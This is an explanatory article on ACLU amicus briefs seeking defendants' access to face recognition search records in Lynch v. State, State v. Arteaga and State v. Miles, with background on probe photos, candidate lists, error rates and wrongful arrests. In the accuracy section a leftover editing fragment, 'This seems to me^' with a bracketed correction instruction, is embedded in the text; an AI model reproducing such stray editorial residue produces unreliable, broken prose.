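# ACLU amicus briefs on defendants' access to face recognition evidence

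## Why would a defendant need to know how a face recognition search was done?

Face recognition software compares a face in one image with stored images and ranks the most similar. Police in the United States use it to identify unknown people in photographs, and a person arrested after such a search may never learn that it took place. Since 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national civil liberties organisation, has filed amicus briefs asking courts to change that. An amicus brief is a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the court's decision. The ACLU has made this argument in three cases. It failed in Lynch v. State in Florida, an appeals court accepted it in State v. Arteaga in New Jersey in 2023, and the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted most of it in State v. Miles in June 2026. The ACLU filed jointly with other groups and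 represented none of the three defendants.

In these briefs, the ACLU argues that prosecutors should tell defendants when police used face recognition to identify them, and give the defence what it needs to challenge the result. In May 2025 it filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union* in Miles with its New Jersey affiliate, the Innocence Project and a technology research group. They ask for a rule that the defence always gets information about the search when police use face recognition to single out a suspect, however strong the prosecution thinks its other evidence is. The argument for this rule is that people make choices throughout a search, and only the police have a record of those choices.

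### From a photograph to a suspect

An officer or analyst first picks the probe photo, the image of an unidentified person that police submit to the search. It may be a still from a shop camera or a picture from social media. Bad light, a turned head or too few pixels can make the software miss the right person or favour a wrong one. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist who tests these products at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a face only 32 pixels by 24 that scored as highly similar to a stranger's.

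Analysts also edit probe photos. In *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a separate brief that other groups offered in Miles, Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues describe a New York police unit that pasted another person's eyes into a probe photo, merged photographs of two people and drew in a missing chin. When one poor image returned nothing useful, an analyst who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, so the search returned people who resembled Harrelson. To detect such edits and substitutions, the defence needs the original image and the exact file that the analyst submitted.

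The choice of database also affects the result. A database of arrest photographs leaves out any culprit the police have never arrested. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but the ACLU points out that it also contains more lookalikes. Old photographs can make a search less reliable too, because faces age. It would be useful for a defendant to have records of the database's name and size, whose pictures it contains, and the date of the picture the search returned.

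The software turns each face into a set of numbers and computes a similarity score between the probe photo and every picture in the database. Each maker uses its own scale. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One 2024 algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which was a failed match. A defence lawyer can't interpret a score of 0.5 without knowing the product, the version and its test results.

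Someone also sets a cutoff for the search, either a minimum score or a fixed number of results. Grother illustrates the minimum score with a product from Clearview AI. At a cutoff of 45, the search returns nobody, so the user lowers it to 42 and gets two leads. A defendant who had the settings of every run, including those that returned nobody, could see that the cutoff had been lowered.

The search gives police a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. The list can be long; the ACLU cites a New York police system that returns two hundred people per search. The full list, with ranks and scores, would give the defence the names of others who looked at least as much like the culprit as the defendant did. An analyst picks one person from the list, and police may then show that person's picture to a witness. The defence would also want the analyst's notes and training record, and an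 account of which pictures the witness saw and what the officers said.

### Why every name on the list can be wrong

Suppose a face recognition system always returns the eight most similar faces in its database. At least seven of them belong to people other than the culprit (leaving aside duplicate pictures), and all eight do if the culprit is not in the database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore puts the false positive rate of such a system at 100% for anyone whose picture is not in the database.

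A minimum score helps because the search can then return nobody when the culprit isn't in the database, though anyone it does return in that case is the wrong person. It also makes the search miss more people who are in the database. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested leading algorithms on 12 million mugshots, with a cutoff so strict that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database returned anyone. The best two algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, and the others missed more than 8%. The researchers note that in investigations the cutoff is effectively zero, and human reviewers must reject the wrong faces.

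People are not very good at picking the right face from a list of candidates. The standard evidence is a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues. As the ACLU reports it, when the right person was missing from the list, untrained participants still chose somebody more than half the time, and trained examiners did so nearly a third of the time. The study is old, but it tested human eyesight and judgment, which have not changed since. A 2020 experiment that the ACLU also cites found that people grew more confident that two photographs showed the same person after hearing that a human or a computer had already matched them, even when the match was wrong.

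A witness may not catch a false match, because face recognition software selects suspects who look like the culprit. In an ordinary investigation, police suspect someone because of a tip or a stolen phone, so a witness who recognises the suspect's face adds new information. But face recognition software may have searched millions of strangers to find a face like the culprit's, and a witness who then sees the resemblance mostly repeats what the software already reported. Frascella and colleagues give the case of Michael Oliver in Detroit, whom an eyewitness picked from a photo array after a false match, although Oliver had visible tattoos and the man in the footage did not.

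The ACLU also argues that lookalikes can fool even people who know the accused. This claim is harder to support in general. Grother lists recognizing familiar faces among the few tasks at which humans may still outperform the software, so an identification by a close relative should count for more than one by a passer-by.

### How accurate the software is

The leading products are close to perfect with good photographs. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, a trade-press report on NIST's March 2025 results, reports that the best algorithm had an error rate of 0.07% on 12 million mugshots. When the probe photos were low-quality webcam pictures, the developer in eleventh place still ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a developer based in France, announced top scores from the latest NIST round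 in August 2026. But the webcam figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, and a low miss rate does not measure how often a search for a culprit who is not in it ends with an innocent person's name.

The ACLU relies on two less flattering NIST figures, and both need careful reading. The first comes from an April 2025 draft, which says error rates on low-quality images are "often in excess of 20% even with the more accurate algorithms". The ACLU applies this to grainy surveillance stills and social media screenshots. But the same sentence appeared in the March 2021 edition, where Grother and colleagues were describing photographs from kiosks resembling cash machines, which often cut off part of the face or caught it looking down. The figure was therefore neither new in 2025 nor measured on surveillance stills. Frascella and colleagues overstate it further when they write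 that error rates "uniformly" rose to at least 20%. The figure does support the more modest point that a very good algorithm can fail if the image is bad enough.

Error rates also varied widely between products, from a few tenths of one percent to more than fifty percent on the same task. Grother and colleagues specify that these errors are misses, meaning searches that failed to find a person who was in the database. A miss can lead to a false accusation, because software that fails to find the culprit will still fill the list with other people. According to the ACLU's summary of NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, some algorithms produced false matches two to five times as often for women as for men, and some produced them about a hundred times as often for East African people as for white men.

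Asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother answers with a list of conditions. A search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the person is in the database, the picture there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is tolerable. Even then there are caveats, twins among them. This seems to me^

 [Correction: delete the fragment "This seems to me^".] A defendant can check none of those conditions without the records of the search.

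### The arrest of Nijeer Parks

In January 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, answered a report of shoplifting in a hotel lobby. The suspect gave them a fake driving licence and fled. According to *Parks v. McCormac* (2024), the ACLU's page on the lawsuit that followed, police sent a blurry, shadowed image of the licence photograph to an investigator in another state, who ran a search and reported Nijeer Parks as a "possible hit".

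A detective compared Parks's state identity card with the fake licence and decided that they showed the same man. A witness confirmed that the licence photograph showed the shoplifter, but never identified Parks. A judge issued a warrant on this evidence, and the ACLU says police concealed the weaknesses of the search from the judge. Parks had a receipt showing that he had been thirty miles away, sending money. The ACLU writes that DNA and a handprint from the scene would also have ruled him out. He spent ten days in jail, and the charges were pending for nearly a year. Frascella and colleagues report that he considered a plea deal for a crime he had not committed.

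The failure here came mostly during human review, when the detective mistook a lookalike for the culprit. With the probe photo and the candidate list, a defence lawyer could have shown how poor the image was and asked who else the search had returned.

Parks sued, and on 29 January 2024 the ACLU and its New Jersey affiliate filed an amicus brief in the federal district court arguing that his civil rights claims should go to trial. Woodbridge later settled for $300,000. The brief concerned a wrongful arrest, whereas the three disclosure cases concern what prosecutors must disclose in a criminal case.

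### How often police keep quiet

The ACLU describes a 2024 Washington Post investigation in which reporters obtained records from police departments in 15 states. The records covered more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years in which police had used face recognition. Authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" that they had used it, and officers' reports often credited a human source or unspecified "investigative means" instead. The ACLU's account gives no percentage, and departments that keep and release such records may well differ from those that don't, so the findings can't establish a national rate. In one case, an officer seeking a warrant for a man named Randal Quran Reid attributed a false match to "a credible source", and police arrested Reid for thefts in a state he had never visited.

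### Relevance and materiality

In discovery, the prosecution gives the defence its evidence and investigative material before trial. In New Jersey, discovery covers anything relevant, meaning anything that tends to prove or disprove a fact that matters to the case. This is a low bar, and the ACLU cites rulings under which a logical connection to a disputed fact is enough.

The US Constitution sets a minimum for disclosure that applies in every state, separate from the state's own rules. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. This evidence, which lawyers call Brady material, includes evidence that only damages the credibility of a prosecution witness. Prosecutors must also find out what the police know. Materiality is hard to show because withheld evidence is material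 only if its absence undermines confidence in the outcome, given everything else in the case.

In a hypothetical burglary case, a face recognition search ranks another man first and the defendant fourth, and a witness then picks out the defendant. Before trial, the candidate list is plainly relevant because it suggests that someone else may have committed the burglary and that police never investigated him. The prosecutor withholds the list, and the jury convicts after hearing that the defendant's fingerprints were on the broken window and the stolen goods were in his home. An appeals court would then ask whether the list was material, meaning whether it would have undermined confidence in the verdict. The court would very probably say no and uphold the conviction. Without the fingerprints and stolen goods, the same list might well be material.

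A court can apply that test to a finished trial, but a prosecutor deciding what to hand over beforehand has to guess, which is why the ACLU argues that prosecutors should not decide whether a search matters. The defendants in Arteaga and Miles asked for the records before trial, while Lynch appealed after a jury had convicted him.

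## What did the ACLU argue in Lynch v. State, and why did Lynch lose?

Willie Lynch learned before his trial that police had used face recognition to identify him, but he never saw the other faces the search returned. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction in December 2018. The ACLU joined the case when Lynch asked the Florida Supreme Court to review that decision.

### A drug sale in Jacksonville

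In September 2015 two undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself "Midnight". He had flagged them down so suddenly that they couldn't start their recording equipment. One officer held a cheap mobile phone to his ear as if on a call and photographed the man. The ACLU's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2019) says the pictures show the seller from an angle and are blurred in places. The officers left without arresting him so that he wouldn't learn they were police.

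Neither officer could name the seller, so they sent a photograph, the address and the nickname "Midnight" to a crime analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. According to Florida's First District Court of Appeal in *Lynch v. State* (2018), she first looked for people whom police had arrested at that address, without success. She then found several people with that nickname, but none looked like the man in the picture. She tried face recognition only after these searches failed.

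She used the Face Analysis Comparison Examination System (FACES), which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office launched in 2001 and makes available to police across Florida. If the face in a probe photo is turned away, software of this kind often rotates it towards the camera and fills in an estimate of the hidden part before making a comparison. The ACLU points out that the seller's face was turned, so FACES would have been comparing a partly estimated face.

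Lynch's booking photo came first on the candidate list, with one star beside it. The analyst didn't know how many stars a photo could get or how the program worked. She also said that the best match is sometimes further down the list.

Accounts of the other candidates differ. Criminal Legal News reports that there were four. The ACLU wrote that no candidate had more than one star and that FACES had identified several other people "with similar confidence". The appeals court wrote that Lynch's photo had only one star but was the highest ranked, and gave no scores for the rest. Several photos may have had one star, with Lynch's ranked first among them, but the court's wording would also fit if only Lynch's had a star. The defence would have had a better argument if other candidates also had one star than if they had none.

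The analyst sent the officers one photo, Lynch's, and his entire criminal record. According to the court, she called him a possible match. Trivedi (2019), an ACLU lawyer, makes the stronger claim in *Florida Is Using Facial Recognition to Convict People* that the analyst presented him as the likely perpetrator. The officers promptly concluded that Lynch was Midnight.

The defence learned about the search eight days before the final pretrial hearing, and questioned the analyst under oath before trial. Lynch, who was representing himself by then, asked the judge to make the State produce the photos of the other Midnights and of the other candidates. The judge refused, ruling that they were not relevant, and later put the public defender back in charge of the defence. A prosecutor had acknowledged that FACES was probably not reliable enough to use as trial evidence. The analyst did not testify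 at trial, but the two officers did. Lynch's only defence was that the officers had identified the wrong man. The jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

### Three reasons for upholding the conviction

On 27 December 2018, the First District Court of Appeal held that Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability that the missing photographs would have changed the verdict, as Brady required. He could not show that the other photos resembled him, so he could not show that they supported his claim that one of the people in them was the culprit. His lawyer had said on the record that she did not want to call the analyst, because the analyst would only back up the officers. The jurors had also compared the officer's photograph with Lynch himself and with confirmed pictures of him.

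Lynch could not meet the first requirement because he had never seen the photographs. Criminal Legal News reports that his appeal lawyer, Victor Holder, had not seen them either. The court also seems to have asked about resemblance to the wrong person. A candidate who looked like the man in the phone picture would have helped Lynch, whether or not the candidate looked like Lynch. The motion for rehearing sought a new trial if any of the photos resembled "the drug seller or Appellant". The trial judge could have settled the question by looking at the photos in private.

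The reason about the analyst has merit. If the defence had told jurors about the other candidates, the jurors would also have learned that a computer ranked Lynch first and that an analyst agreed. That is a serious risk for a defence built on mistaken identity. But Lynch's lawyer weighed that risk without seeing the other candidates' photographs, and a close lookalike among them might have changed her mind.

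The State's best point is that the jurors compared Lynch with the man in the picture themselves, which didn't require them to trust the software or the police. But a lookalike can mislead jurors as easily as witnesses. The more people who looked just as similar, the less Lynch's resemblance proved, and the withheld photos were directly relevant to how many there were.

Lynch also argued that the trial judge should have excluded the officers' identifications. The court was willing to assume that police had used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure, but it found no substantial likelihood of a mistake. The officers had spent a few minutes with the seller, much of it face to face, and had paid enough attention to take photographs. One was certain the seller was Lynch, and the other had seen Lynch in the area before. Only about eight days had passed between the sale and the identification.

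The court found the facts similar to those of Manson v. Brathwaite (1977), in which the US Supreme Court allowed an undercover officer's identification of a drug seller from a single photograph. But the court gave too little weight to the fact that a fellow officer suggested the suspect in Manson after hearing a description of the seller, while the suggestion in Lynch's case came from a face recognition search for lookalikes.

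### Asking the Florida Supreme Court to step in

The ACLU and its Florida affiliate filed their brief on 11 March 2019, jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and the Innocence Project. The groups first had to show that the Florida Supreme Court could hear the case. That court can take up a question of great public importance if the lower appeals court certifies it, but the groups acknowledged that the appeals court below, the First District, had not done so.

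They therefore relied on two other grounds. First, they argued that the decision conflicted with Brown v. State (2015), in which another Florida appeals court held that a trial judge who learns of a possible discovery violation must hold a hearing on it. Second, they argued that the First District had expressly, and wrongly, interpreted the federal Constitution. In its brief opposing review, the State argued that the decision neither conflicted with any other decision nor expressly interpreted the Constitution, and that photographs of non-matching people would not have cleared Lynch.

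The groups also argued that the scale of FACES was a reason for the court to step in. More than 240 agencies had access, and over 5,000 users ran up to 8,000 searches a month across 33 million faces. Yet Lynch's appeared to be the only reported Florida case about the system, which the ACLU took as a sign of widespread nondisclosure. This is weak evidence, because most criminal cases never produce a published opinion. The Pinellas County public defender gave stronger evidence when he said that his office had never received any face recognition information in a Brady disclosure in the 15 years FACES had been running.

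### The unsure witness

In the brief, the groups' central argument was a comparison between FACES and a human eyewitness. They argued that if a witness had picked Lynch out of a lineup but said that several other people also looked like the seller, the prosecution would have had to disclose that, and that the same should hold when software identifies the others. They cited Floyd v. State (2005), in which the Florida Supreme Court considered undisclosed interviews that pointed to two other possible culprits.

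The ACLU also argued that the confidence rating for Lynch's match was Brady material, which prosecutors must disclose to the defense. Courts had treated evidence that a witness was "uncertain" or "unsure" as Brady material, and FACES, the face recognition system, had given Lynch one star. Trivedi writes that jurors who heard a witness say she was "one-star confident" would want to know what that meant and whether she thought anyone else was equally likely to be the seller.

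The comparison works less well for the other candidates than the groups suggest. A witness who names a second man saw the crime, but appearing on a candidate list is very weak evidence against anyone. Prosecutors could fairly reply that being on the list doesn't make four people suspects. But Lynch also became a suspect through that list, so the defence had good reason to show the jury how weak the original lead was.

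A star rating is also a poor equivalent of a witness's doubts, because a low score may reflect the camera angle more than any difference between the two faces. The groups accepted in a footnote that the software's confidence is not the same as the probability that two photos match. In Lynch's case, nobody involved seems to have known what one star meant, and the defence could not find out without the manual or the test results.

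### A lineup of one

The groups also argued that sending the officers only Lynch's photo amounted to showing eyewitnesses a one-person lineup. Experts generally recommend including at least six people. The analyst had also sent the officers Lynch's criminal record, which made him look to them like the sort of person who might have committed the crime. The ACLU wrote that courts had thrown out identifications made after less suggestive procedures, including one in which the defendant was the only tall man in the lineup and the only one wearing a leather coat.

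This is a good description of what happened to the officers, but only an indirect argument for disclosure. The groups conceded that the usual remedy for a suggestive lineup is to exclude the identification, but argued that Lynch needed the other photographs to show how suggestive the procedure had been.

The amicus brief's use of Manson was also awkward. It quoted two passages about the danger of showing a witness a single suspect and attributed them to the Supreme Court, but both come from Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent. Marshall was drawing on earlier majority opinions, so the warning itself has good authority, but the majority in Manson allowed the single-photo identification into evidence.

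### Do courtroom identifications cure the problem?

Both officers identified Lynch in front of the jury, so the State could argue that the search was irrelevant. The groups responded by citing Kyles v. Whitley, a 1995 US Supreme Court murder case. Prosecutors had withheld inconsistent eyewitness statements and a printout of car licence plates from the crime scene that did not include Kyles's. Although four witnesses had identified Kyles in court, the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, partly because the defence could have used the withheld material to attack the investigation for failing to consider another suspect.

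Under Kyles, withheld evidence can be material even when witnesses testify confidently in court. The case also supports letting a defendant use such evidence to show that police were careless, even if it doesn't identify the real culprit. In Lynch's case, the officers had accepted the analyst's suggestion without investigating further.

But the withheld evidence in Kyles was much stronger because it undermined particular eyewitnesses' testimony. Nobody knows whether the photographs in Lynch's case would have undermined anything. Lynch's lawyers also knew about the search and had questioned the analyst, so they could already have told the jury about the single star and the lone photograph, but they chose not to call her.

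### What the ACLU wanted Lynch to receive

Lynch had asked the trial judge for photographs. The groups argued that he should have received much more:

- the other possible matches
- the range of possible star ratings
- a working copy of the software, and its source code
- the underlying model and the data on which the developer trained it
- the operating manual and other documentation
- any studies testing whether the system worked
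- information about the analyst's lack of training in comparing faces, and about her choice to send only Lynch's photo

They added that defendants should generally be able to question the people who built and used the system.

The source code is the hardest item to justify. The groups cited research in which even experienced programmers made mistakes in almost 1% of the expressions they wrote, and a 2008 case in which an expert found 19,500 errors in a breathalyser's code. The expert thought nine of those could affect a reading. Errors in code are evidently common, but few matter. NIST measures the accuracy of face recognition products by running them, without reading their code. An expert with a working copy of FACES could likewise have rerun the search with the other phone pictures to see whether Lynch still came first.

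The other photographs were a much easier request because they already existed, involved no trade secrets, and could have shown whether Lynch stood out from the other candidates. The groups asked for everything at once, which gave the court little sense of which items mattered most.

### What remains of the ruling

The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Court Ruling Denying Criminal Defendant Access to Nonmatches* (blog post, 20 July 2019) reports that the court found it "lacks jurisdiction" because there was no "express and direct" conflict with another decision. The justices therefore never decided whether the ACLU was right about *Brady*.

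The First District's ruling stands, and it binds Florida trial courts unless another of the state's appeals courts disagrees. The court held only that Lynch had not shown prejudice "under these circumstances", which is narrower than the blog post's reading that prosecutors need not hand over non-matching photographs. A defendant with weaker evidence against him, or with some proof that another candidate resembled the culprit, could still win, but a defendant who can't see the candidate list will struggle to produce that proof. Two later Florida opinions, Greene v. State and Hayes v. State, cite Lynch on other issues, namely jail clothing in front of a jury and how appeals courts review identification evidence.

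### FACES and the arrest of Robert Dillon

FACES has grown since the ACLU's brief. By 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, including driving licence photographs, and at least 196 agencies had access, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest. The earlier figure of 240 agencies may have been calculated differently.

The plaintiff is Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, and this time the ACLU represents him. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search and, according to the investigating officer's notes, reported a "93% match" to Dillon. The restaurant manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. She had described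 the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon told the officer he had never been to the city. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

It is unclear whether FACES was responsible. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on 10 June 2026, named FACES as the system that police had used and included the Pinellas County sheriff among the defendants. His office told Good Morning America that the claim it had failed to train officers was "patently false" and that face recognition results are never "matches". WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports the office's view that only the officer who decided there was enough evidence for an arrest is liable. On 13 July, the ACLU filed an amended complaint that no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.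 It now alleges only that the Jacksonville office has access to FACES among other systems.

In the amended complaint, the ACLU also presents Lynch's case as an early warning to the Jacksonville office. It alleges that the analyst admitted at Lynch's trial that she did not understand the algorithm, but she said this in her pretrial deposition, and the appeals court's opinion makes clear that she did not testify at trial. The ACLU also lists Lynch in a section on wrongful arrests, although no court has found that police arrested the wrong man.

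Dillon's case resembles Lynch's in what the analyst or sergeant told investigators. The ACLU alleges, on information and belief, that the sergeant did not tell the investigating officer how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored. Dillon is seeking damages and new police policies on face recognition. Because prosecutors dropped the charges before trial, no Florida court had a reason in his case to revisit whether a defendant may see the material Lynch had requested.

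## What did State v. Arteaga require prosecutors to disclose?

In June 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga eleven kinds of information about the face recognition search that had led police to him. He had asked for thirteen before trial, and prosecutors had already supplied two. The court granted his request in full, as the ACLU had urged, but didn't accept every reason the ACLU gave.

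### One robbery, two searches

On 29 November 2019, a man walked into a shop in West New York, New Jersey, that repaired phones and wired money abroad. According to the three-judge panel's opinion in *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023), he grabbed cash that an employee, Yennifer Vasquez-Arias, had just counted, hit her with a handgun when she tried to stop him, and escaped with $8,950. The manager, Judy Cardozo, was out at the time. When she watched the footage, she thought she recognised a man who had nervously asked her about a phone case on an earlier visit.

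Detectives sent a still from the footage to a state police intelligence centre in New Jersey. An investigator there found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Instead, the detectives sent all their raw footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD), where a detective picked a new still, searched the department's databases and returned Arteaga as a "possible match". Garvie's *Face Recognition Technology* reproduces the NYPD's report, which carried a warning that the result was "merely a lead" and not probable cause to arrest.

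Police then put the NYPD's picture of Arteaga into two photo arrays, each with five pictures of other men. Vasquez-Arias and Cardozo both chose him. His lawyers pointed out that Vasquez-Arias saw her array three weeks after the robbery and hesitated for over two minutes, and that Cardozo had trouble because of the robber's hat and different facial hair. A detective asked each woman if she was one hundred percent sure, and both said yes.

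Arteaga lived in Queens, New York, and said he had never been to New Jersey. He told police he had spent the day with relatives north of New York City. A friend of his aunt had seen him there but died of COVID-19 before confirming it, according to New Jersey Monitor's August 2024 news report *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use*.

The trial judge found flaws in how police had run the identifications but ruled that a jury could hear them. In May 2022 she refused to order any more discovery about the search. Arteaga got permission to appeal that refusal, so the appeals court took up the question before trial.

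### The thirteen items

The defence's letter to prosecutors listed thirteen requests, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What the defence asked for |
|---|---|
| Software and error rates | 1. The software's name and maker, and the version and year of each algorithm<br>2. The source code<br>3. The facial features the software measures, and how much weight it gives each<br>4. Its error rates, and how anyone calculated them<br>5. Its results in NIST's tests |
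| Images and candidate list | 6. The original probe photo<br>7. Every edited copy, with a list of the edits<br>8. The database photo of Arteaga, with its rank or score<br>9. An explanation of the scoring scale<br>10. The full candidate list, or the first twenty names if it was longer |
| Database | 11. Its size, where its photos came from, how long they stayed there, how often anyone purged them, how a person could get removed, who had access, how it was maintained, and its privacy policy |
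| Analyst | 12. The analyst's report and notes<br>13. The analyst's name, training and qualifications |

Prosecutors supplied items 8 and 10 before the appeal, though they gave only the first ten candidates for each still. They also handed over the stills and some short handwritten notes by an analyst, which overlap with items 6 and 12. Many of the results came as two separate lists because the NYPD ran algorithms from two companies, NEC and Rank One Computing, according to Frascella, Wiener and colleagues in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed by a group of privacy and defence organisations. The defence therefore seems to have known who made the software, but not which versions the NYPD had used.

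The version matters because a lawyer can use it to look up the algorithm's test results and argue that a weak or outdated product picked out the defendant. An expert with the source code could look for design flaws. Item 3 may be impossible to answer for newer products. Lerer (2025), the public defender who argued Arteaga's appeal, explains in a later brief, *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, that older software measured distances between facial features, while newer software uses neural networks that learn from examples. The maker of a neural network may have no list of measured features to hand over.

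A lawyer could check the probe photos for edits, and a defence investigator could use the candidate list to find someone who looked more like the robber or lived near the shop. The scores are of little use without item 9. The NYPD's scores looked like "586.000", and Frascella and colleagues couldn't tell whether that related to a percentage or another scale.

The database request was especially important because the robbery took place in New Jersey, and the robber may not have been in the NYPD's database. Frascella and colleagues write that the NYPD searched its own mugshots, along with photographs from desk appearance tickets and pistol licence applications. If the robber was not in any of these photographs, every person on the candidate list was probably innocent. The database's privacy policy seems less likely to help a jury decide whether Arteaga robbed the shop.

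The analyst's notes and training record would help a lawyer question why the analyst chose Arteaga over the other candidates. NYPD analysts could also see candidates' arrest histories, which might sway a close decision. Arteaga's mugshot was in the system because of two earlier convictions, neither for robbery.

### What the ACLU added to the defence's case

The ACLU of New Jersey says the state's Office of the Public Defender represented Arteaga. His lawyers argued that he needed the records to present a complete defence, and that New Jersey's discovery rule entitled him to them. They noted that nobody had claimed the software was a trade secret. They said the court should bar both witnesses' identifications from the trial if prosecutors didn't produce the records.

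The ACLU filed its brief on 26 September 2022 with its New Jersey affiliate and the Innocence Project. The groups relied mainly on Brady and repeated the comparison to an unsure witness that they had made in their Lynch brief. They also had a better precedent than in Lynch, State v. Feldman (1992), in which a New Jersey trial court ordered prosecutors to disclose the full list of candidates from a computerised fingerprint search. An operator had sent police only one name from that list, and the defendant wanted to show that other people's prints matched as closely. The search clearly resembles a face recognition search, but Mawla's opinion doesn't discuss Feldman.

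To avoid the problem of materiality, the groups cited federal rulings that prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence before trial without predicting its effect on the verdict. The argument was sensible because the case had no verdict yet.

They also argued that the photo arrays were unfair because Arteaga's picture came from a search for lookalikes, while officers had picked the other five by hand. Using other people from the candidate list as fillers would have been fairer. Mawla replied that the reason police suspect someone has no bearing on whether an array is fair. But this doesn't really address the ACLU's concern that the lookalike found by the software would resemble the robber more than the fillers did.

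The groups' other main argument concerned the "prosecution team", meaning all the agencies acting for the prosecution in a case, whose files the prosecutor can be required to obtain and disclose. If New Jersey police could send a search to New York and then disclaim New York's records, they could avoid Brady by outsourcing their investigations. The ACLU proposed three questions from a federal case, United States v. Risha:

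- Was the other agency acting on the prosecution's behalf?
- How closely did the two sides work together or share resources?
- Did the prosecution have ready access to the evidence?

The NYPD had run the search at New Jersey's request, so the ACLU had good answers to the first two. Access was harder, and the ACLU acknowledged that the local prosecutor might not directly control the NYPD's files. It argued that "ready access" should be read more broadly, since the defence had asked for specific records that the NYPD held.

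The separate brief by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) dealt more with the technology. Its most interesting point is that New Jersey's failed search helps Arteaga, at least a little, but only if his photograph was in the databases searched. NACDL's *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision* says the court adopted many of that brief's arguments. Mawla credited nobody in particular, but found the expert's evidence and the sources cited by the defence and the amici convincing, so it is hard to say how much difference the ACLU made.

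### State v. Pickett and secret software

The court took its test for secret software from *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case in the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division. Police arrested Pickett after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. They recovered guns and a ski mask, but some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to a company whose program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better a sample fits a suspect's DNA than an unrelated person's. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask.

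Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code to challenge TrueAllele at a hearing on whether the science was reliable enough for trial. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision and held that the defence could examine the code under a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it. The judges had practical reasons to distrust secret code. In 2017, after a federal judge unsealed the code of a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, reviewers found that it didn't work as intended. Prosecutors tried to appeal, but the New Jersey Supreme Court turned them down in *State v. Pickett* (2021).

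Pickett concerns proprietary information, which is material a software maker keeps secret as its property, such as source code. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, explains that whoever wants to withhold such information must first show good cause to protect it. If they do, the burden shifts to the defendant to show a particularized need, meaning a case-specific reason to obtain it. The judge then considers four factors:

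- whether there is a rational basis for ordering someone to try to produce the information, including how far expert testimony supports the request
- how specific the request is
- how the court could protect the maker's secrets, for example with a protective order
- anything else that matters on the facts of the case

In Arteaga, prosecutors never claimed that the software was proprietary, so they never tried to show good cause for keeping it secret. Judge Mawla found a particularized need anyway, because Arteaga's request was specific, made with an expert's help, and not unduly burdensome.

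### Why the court ordered disclosure

The expert was Derek Riley, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee School of Engineering. He explained in a written declaration that nobody could judge the search's reliability without understanding the software's model, its training data, and its performance on images like those in this case. Lerer writes that prosecutors never disputed the defence's account of how these systems work and how they fail. They argued that none of it mattered because two witnesses had identified Arteaga.

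Mawla gave three reasons why the records mattered. They could help the defence attack the witnesses' credibility, because if the software had picked the wrong man, the photo arrays did not include the culprit. They could also help the defence challenge the thoroughness of the police investigation. And they might point to another culprit, if the search had returned other plausible suspects.

The trial judge had accepted the prosecution's view that the software merely supplied a photograph and the evidence came from the witnesses. She had also distinguished Pickett because prosecutors there wanted an expert to present the program's results to the jury, while prosecutors in Arteaga did not plan to mention face recognition at trial. Mawla answered with State v. Ghigliotty (2020), in which a firearms expert claimed to have relied only on a microscope, but had changed his mind about whether a bullet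 came from the defendant's gun because of new imaging software. The appeals court required a hearing on the software. The same logic applies to Arteaga, whom police had no reason to suspect before the face recognition search.

Using this material is risky for the defence. Police officers in New Jersey normally can't tell a jury why they put someone in a photo array, because jurors might assume that police had secret evidence of guilt. A defence lawyer who attacks the search invites the officers to explain it, and some jurors may be impressed that a computer chose the defendant. Mawla left it to the defence to decide whether to take that risk.

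Prosecutors also argued that the records' value to Arteaga was "purely speculative". Mawla answered that Arteaga could only speculate because he hadn't seen them. This is the best part of the opinion, since accepting the prosecutors' argument would let them defeat a request by keeping the defence ignorant.

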